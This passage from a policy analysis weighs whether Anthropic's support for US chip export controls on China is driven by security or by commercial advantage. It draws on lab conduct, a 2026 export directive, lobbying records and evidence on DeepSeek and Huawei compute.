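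The distillation claims provide little evidence of whether security or commercial advantage motivates Anthropic. Copying threatens its revenue, but the company also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that hinder users from making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. In a June 2026 letter to lawmakers, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation and suggested that the government "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese labs. It pointed out that Alibaba has American investors and a New York listing. Penalizing the companies that did the copying would target the harm more closely than banning every Chinese model, though it would also hurt a competitor.

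### OpenAI and Google kept some of the customers

OpenAI and Google have not gone as far in refusing Chinese-owned companies. They confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply subsidiaries of Chinese groups in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong, according to the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The sales were legal, although the parent groups are on a US list of companies accused of links to the Chinese army. If refusing Chinese-owned companies were simply good business, other American labs would have had reason to do it too.

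| Lab | Users in mainland China | Chinese-owned companies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Barred | Barred if majority-owned, since September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Direct access blocked | Some allowed where OpenAI can enforce safeguards |
| Google | | Subsidiaries served in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong |

OpenAI restricts access by location. It publishes a list of countries and territories where it supports use of its application programming interface (API), the service through which developers build its models into their own products. It may block accounts that use the API from anywhere else. Asked about Chinese-owned companies abroad, OpenAI told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access."

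OpenAI had also turned away Chinese customers before Anthropic's ban. ChatGPT was never available in mainland China, but many startups there had built products on the API when OpenAI moved to cut them off in June 2024, as Daily Sabah (2024) reported. The block was due to start on 9 July, according to CoinGeek. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* found that no government had forced the decision and called it "likely prophylactic". Chinese AI companies immediately courted the affected developers. OpenAI therefore also lost customers and helped Chinese competitors, although a company that expects new rules may prefer to act before they arrive. Without an estimate of the lost revenue, OpenAI's loss can't be compared with Anthropic's.

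OpenAI still sells to some Chinese-owned companies, which is in tension with its requests to Washington. Lehane warned that the Chinese government could put pressure on DeepSeek, but it could equally put pressure on a Chinese group that buys OpenAI's models through Singapore. The dangers are different, though. The customer could pass what it builds to the Chinese military, but it could not plant a hidden fault in American infrastructure by using an American model. OpenAI responds that it sells only where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse.

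A lab seeking commercial advantage would ask for limits on Chinese products and keep selling to Chinese companies wherever the law allowed. OpenAI's conduct comes close to that, except for the 2024 block. A lab concerned with security might do the same if it trusted its monitoring, so OpenAI's conduct is modest evidence for a commercial motive. Google's sales are harder to use as evidence, because the test needs a public demand that the sales contradict. Google complained that the Diffusion Rule burdened cloud providers, and selling to more customers is consistent with that complaint.

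The comparison strengthens the case that Anthropic gave something up, since OpenAI faced the same copying and chose to keep some of the revenue. But Anthropic may have had fewer Chinese-owned customers than OpenAI or a worse shortage of computing power. The ban also gave Anthropic something to cite in Washington, and Chhabra told the Senate about it three months later. If a costly action multiplies the odds of a security motive by 5 when it has no hidden benefit, and by 1.25 when it certainly has one, then a factor of 2 or 3 seems fair for the ban. That would raise a 50% probability of a security motive to between 67% and 75%.

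### When export controls reached Anthropic's own models

To be consistent, a lab that backs controls on other companies' products should accept reasonable controls on its own. Anthropic has proposed some, on model weights and on Chinese companies' use of leading American models. Neither would have cost it much, because it does not release its weights and already refuses those customers. A legal limit on Chinese companies' use would cost OpenAI and Google more, because they would lose sales that Anthropic has already given up.

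The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were much harsher. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models after the US government ordered it to suspend access for everyone who was not a US national. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was on sale to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers.

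The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic called it an "export controls directive" and attributed it to concern about jailbreaking, which means using tricks to get past a model's safety controls. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

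Anthropic complied but objected that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models shared them. It shut the models off for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. It also joined Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in proposing a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks.

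Anthropic can consistently support keeping chips from China and oppose this order, because the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including a French engineer working in California or a Japanese hospital. Just Security called its breadth unprecedented. Anthropic already barred users in China and companies with majority-Chinese owners, so nearly all the legitimate customers it lost were Americans or people in countries that its own policy treats as acceptable. A critic could still say that Anthropic wants export controls only until they apply to Anthropic, but that charge would be fair if the company had objected to a ban on Chinese users.

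Anthropic's stated objection, that the government had overrated a particular weakness, also differed from the usual complaint about chip controls. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, made the usual complaint in his CSIS column, using the June order as an example. He argued that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and foreign countries to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and communications satellites. Anthropic would have been plainly inconsistent if it had used this argument to defend its own exports while rejecting it for Nvidia's.

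Politics also makes Anthropic's response to the order harder to interpret. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February 2026, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling it out. Anthropic had reason to resist an order it thought unfair, whatever it believed about export controls. Its compliance is even weaker evidence of its motives, because a company has to obey an order whether it cares about security or profit. The episode therefore does little to show which motive matters more. An order that stopped only sales to Chinese-owned companies would test OpenAI and Google better than Anthropic, because they still have such sales to lose.

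### What lobbying reports can and cannot show

A company could praise export controls in public and lobby against them in private, so its lobbying is another way to check whether its conduct matches its words. American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to file a report, form LD-2, every quarter. A company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. For each broad subject, it lists the specific issues or bills, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted.

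A company does not have to state its position on a bill in its lobbying report. A lab that lobbies for the Chip Security Act and a chipmaker that lobbies against it could file identical entries. The company also does not have to divide its spending by issue. If it reports $1 million for a quarter and lists export controls beside copyright, energy and state AI laws, it might have spent $20,000 or $900,000 on export controls. A rising total may mean only that the company has grown or that Congress is considering more AI bills. Outside lobbying firms separately report fees that are already included in the client's total, so adding the two counts those fees twice.

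Lobbying totals for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia cannot show which company cares more about China, or why. The lists of bills each company lobbied on are more useful. A lab that lobbied for the GAIN AI Act, which put American chip buyers first, but ignored the MATCH Act, which would not free up any chips for them, would seem to care mainly about its own chip supply. The disclosure forms don't show which side a company took on a bill, so an observer would have to check its public statements too.

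### Anthropic leaves its trade association

In September 2026, Anthropic publicly broke with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association, over three bills. ITI had asked the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to strip the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills from the annual defence bill, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in global markets. Anthropic supported all three bills and ended its ITI membership (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*).

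Companies often rely on trade associations to oppose measures they don't want to oppose in their own names. Anthropic could have kept praising the bills while its membership fees helped pay for the campaign against them. By leaving ITI, it gave up that option and the group's help on other issues, and broke publicly with a group that includes Google, one of its chip suppliers. This is good evidence that Anthropic wants the bills to pass. It is much weaker evidence of why, because a lab that wanted the bills to slow down Chinese competitors would also have reason to leave.

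Anthropic probably also lost little by leaving. It can lobby for itself, and the break brought it publicity four days before Amodei published the essay asking Washington for the same kind of controls. A lab motivated by either security or commercial advantage might therefore have left.

OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were also members of ITI. An ITI spokesperson described opposition to the bills as a "broad consensus position" and said that the members were "aligned". A broad consensus need not include every member, and a company may stay in an association for its work on taxes or privacy while disagreeing about chips. Nvidia's opposition to limits on its Chinese sales is clear from its own lobbying against GAIN. OpenAI's membership is harder to interpret, because Lehane proposed in March 2025 extending export controls to components for making advanced chips, which is close to the MATCH Act's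 aim. OpenAI may have changed its mind, disliked the details of the bill or left the matter to ITI. Google's objection to the Diffusion Rule concerned limits on many countries, so it does not show what Google thinks of bills aimed mainly at China. A letter to Congress from OpenAI or Google about the three bills would be better evidence of that company's position than its ITI membership.

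## What can the effects of chip controls on DeepSeek and Huawei show about motive?

A lab that backs chip controls relies partly on the claim that they slow China's AI developers. Even if that claim is true, it cannot by itself show whether the lab is motivated by security or commercial advantage, because slower Chinese progress serves both. If the controls fail, a lab could ask for stricter ones for either reason.

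How a lab responds to evidence about the controls may reveal more about its motive. A lab that wants security needs to know whether the controls work, so it should be willing to say in advance what would count as failure, and to change its advice if they fail. If it wants an advantage over Chinese rivals, it only needs the US government to keep the controls. The difference is one of degree, because people sincerely concerned about security also cling to policies, and a profit-seeking lab may revise a detail to stay credible. The test applies mainly to Anthropic, which has published the most checkable forecasts.

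### Amodei's defence of the controls after R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published days later, disputed that conclusion.

Amodei's argument began with cost. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model underlying R1, and commentators compared that with the billions that American companies spend. Amodei replied that the billions cover a company's whole research effort, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the best American models, which he estimated accounted for another factor of two in training cost. Together, these factors imply that a model like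 V3 would cost about an eighth as much to train as American models of a year earlier. Eight times $6 million is $48 million, which is within the range he gave for Sonnet, so DeepSeek was roughly on trend.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei guessed that major American labs had two or three times as many. The reported mix included H100s, which smugglers must have supplied, H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal. He took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s.

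The third step in Amodei's argument was a forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, so well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. The United States and its allies could then be the only countries with the most powerful AI, at least for a time.

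The first two steps are reasonable, but they weaken the claim that the controls had achieved much by then. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies". If so, the controls had changed which chips DeepSeek owned without slowing it much, and the case for the controls depended on the forecast.

### Could any result count against the controls?

Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's releases made controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* paraphrased this as a claim that DeepSeek proves the need for controls. A critic could object that Amodei would read any result as support for controls, taking Chinese success as evidence that they are too loose and Chinese difficulty as evidence that they work.

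Probability theory makes the objection precise. Let W be the claim that controls slow Chinese developers substantially, and E the appearance of a strong Chinese model. Then

$$P(W)=P(W\mid E)\,P(E)+P(W\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

E and its absence cannot both raise the probability of W, because the probability of W before the result is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result. Suppose someone gives W a probability of 70% and E, a strong Chinese model, a probability of 40%. If E lowers the probability of W to 60%, the absence of E must raise it to about 77%.

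Amodei does not quite break this rule, because he wrote that controls had become more important, and a policy can become more important while looking less effective if the rival it holds back has grown stronger. Anthropic's *2028*, a paper published in May 2026, comes closer to breaking it. The paper calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. On that account, the controls would count as successful whether a Chinese model was far behind the frontier or close to it, because a close one would be taken as evidence of loopholes.

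The best reply is that controls take time to work and that some chips are smuggled past them. Chips bought before a ban keep working for years, and DeepSeek could train V3 in late 2024 on H800s that Nvidia had sold legally in 2023. Smuggling weakens a ban but doesn't make it useless, because smuggled chips cost more and are harder to assemble into a large, uniform cluster. Both points are true, but an advocate of controls could use them to postpone a verdict indefinitely. Amodei did at least give a period, 2026 to 2027, which is now half over.

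### Evidence of a shortage

In July 2026 a transcript of an investor meeting held by DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng spread online. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) notes that Bloomberg had not verified it. Chinese media reported that Liang spoke of relying on Nvidia chips and of China's persistent lag. DeepSeek then suspended a funding round, partly because the reports frustrated Liang, according to people familiar with the matter. That reaction makes the transcript more likely to be genuine.

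Compute is probably not the only thing that keeps Chinese labs behind. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) reads DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's remarks as blaming compute alone. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang also blames a lack of high-quality labelled data. American labs started collecting this data earlier, and Liang said that the pace of catching up "isn't set by money or cards", meaning chips. He was asking for money, so he had little reason to invent a problem that money could not fix.

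Other Chinese developers also describe a shortage. Practitioners at a Chinese AI conference in the summer of 2026 put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. In November 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted an oversupply of computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). But Huawei sells AI chips and has reason to reassure customers that it can deliver them.

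Production estimates are better evidence than any of these statements. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. Measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's total. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

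The size of China's data centres also reflects the shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and other data to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

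### Evidence of adaptation

Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close to American labs. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek-V3 matched American models seven to ten months older. The two estimates use different methods, and American labs have stronger models they have not released, but the estimates don't indicate that the gap has grown.

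Huawei's chips have also become useful for inference (running a finished model to answer users). In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system already handled substantial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), the typical reply began within 0.3 seconds, and each reply then ran at roughly 138 tokens a second. At those speeds, a user would hardly notice which chips the service ran on. However, DeepSeek chose the sample, and the system had already processed and stored most of the input, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

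Training on Chinese chips is harder than inference. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three to five Huawei Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in training. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, which Cunningham finds technically plausible, but the model performed well below the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Cunningham concludes that controls raise costs and cause delays, but that they increasingly affect how Chinese developers design models more than whether they can build them.

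### How the forecasts have held up

Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that Huawei would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he called this almost irrelevant because the critical period would fall between 2026 and 2030. He put the largest possible American lead at about two years.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in computing power will grow greatly | January 2025 | Largely right |
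| Several companies can make good reasoning models, but soon only a few will | January 2025 | Wrong so far |
| Huawei's chips will not come close to American ones soon | February 2025 | Right for training, less so for inference |
| Huawei will make 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | May 2026 | On course for 2026 |
| Closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | May 2026 | Untested |

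Anthropic took the 4% and 2% figures from an outside analysis of the two companies' plans, so checking them tests its choice of sources more than its judgement. The last forecast matters most for policy, but it is hard to prove wrong, because if Congress does nothing and China stays close, that matches the second of the paper's two scenarios. The outcome would clearly count against Anthropic only if Congress closed the loopholes and China still stayed close, and the company has not said that it would then change its mind.

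Amodei's forecast about millions of chips is harder to score because he did not define it precisely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 2.3 million Ascends in 2025 and 2026 together, so by simple count China has millions of chips. Measured in H100s, however, the 2026 output is still below one million. No known Chinese site comes near a million either. A reader could therefore conclude that the controls met Amodei's standard or that they missed it, so it is a poor test of whether they failed.

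Anthropic has changed some of its advice. In February 2025 Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies renting American chips abroad than about them owning chips, because Washington could cut off access to rented chips at once. By May 2026 Anthropic listed foreign data centres among the main loopholes, citing a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in Southeast Asia. Asking for stricter rules was a sensible response to new evidence, but a lab trying to hold back rivals would also have asked for them.

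Anthropic's stance on selling model access to China also changed, against its commercial interest. Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting a model's time to people in China for work such as drug development was "a useful form of trade" that should happen. An American lab would benefit from a policy that denied China chips but let it buy access to American models. Seven months after the interview, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers everywhere. An observer who has already counted that ban as evidence of a security motive shouldn't count it again here.

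### Why the effect of controls is hard to isolate

To measure what the controls have done, an observer would need to know how Chinese AI would have developed without them. A rough calculation shows how much else is going on. Suppose a developer has $k$ times less computing power than the leader, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of $g$ each year. If both have the same methods, the developer falls behind by

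$$t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

With Horinger's figure of 7%, $k$ is about 14, and with Amodei's estimate of 4 for $g$, the lag is about 23 months. If the developer's computing power also doubles every year, $g$ is 8 and the lag is about 15 months. Raschka estimates a lag of three months. With $g$ at 4, that would fit a shortage of only about 1.4-fold, not 14-fold, so something appears to make up for a factor of about ten.

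Smuggled chips could supply part of the computing power Chinese labs need. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that, in the leaked minutes, Liang said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and therefore needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did. Anthropic cites federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion but not $10 billion. The alleged diversion falls between those amounts, though prosecutors found it.

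Rented chips could supply more, but nobody outside the industry knows how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that American rules don't cap remote access and that cloud companies don't publish what Chinese customers use. If most of the missing factor comes from renting, the controls have moved Chinese training abroad more than they have slowed it.

Licensed sales are easier to count but have varied with policy. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that most estimates of the H20s available in China in 2025 were between 300,000 and 400,000, though some reached a million. Shipments had still not resumed that December, according to Caixin Global. The stronger H200 could matter far more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than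 it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Huawei's current output is higher than China could achieve alone, because it relies partly on foreign supplies. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled processor wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026, and estimates that about a third of that year's Ascend chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory.

Distillation and better algorithms could account for the rest. Anthropic stresses distillation and argues that better algorithms cannot replace chips, because finding them takes many experiments. But Chinese developers have also designed models that need less computing power. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 3% of them for each token, which by Cunningham's estimate cut its training computation by a factor of 33. American labs can use this method too, so it does not by itself explain the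 narrow gap. If distillation closed most of the gap, tighter chip controls would do less than Anthropic expects.

### What each motive predicts if controls speed up Huawei

Nvidia argues that a ban on its chips sends customers to Huawei. Some evidence supports this. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said export controls forced the company to build its own supply chain. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and improves the software for Huawei's chips as part of a trade between the two companies. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

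Beijing already wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls, and Anthropic points out that China's main industrial programmes began years earlier. According to the leaked minutes, Liang bought Huawei's chips mainly to support a domestic industry. So some of Huawei's progress would have happened without any American ban. The ban on chips also brings Huawei customers, while the controls on chipmaking equipment hold it back.

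If researchers found that the controls speed Huawei up overall, the advice of a lab with a security motive should depend on when Huawei gains. If the gains came only after 2030, the lab could still support the controls, because it expects the decisive years to come earlier. Amodei has already taken this position. A lab with a commercial motive would also still support the controls, since its rivals would be weaker in the meantime.

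If Huawei's gains came before 2030, the predictions from the two motives would differ more. A lab worried about security would have reason to accept some sales of weaker Nvidia chips that kept customers away from Huawei, while asking for stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. Those sales would give Chinese labs more computing power and could leave less for American ones. A lab seeking commercial advantage would therefore be more likely to keep asking for the ban and find another reason for it, such as distillation or American market share.

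A reversal would therefore be strong evidence of a security motive, but continued support for the ban would be only weak evidence against one. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab would drop its support with probability 0.3 under a security motive and 0.03 under a commercial one. Dropping it would multiply the odds of a security motive by 10, while keeping it would multiply them by 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72. The second change is small because even a lab motivated by security would probably doubt the finding or decide that the early lead outweighed the drawback. No lab has faced this choice yet, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.
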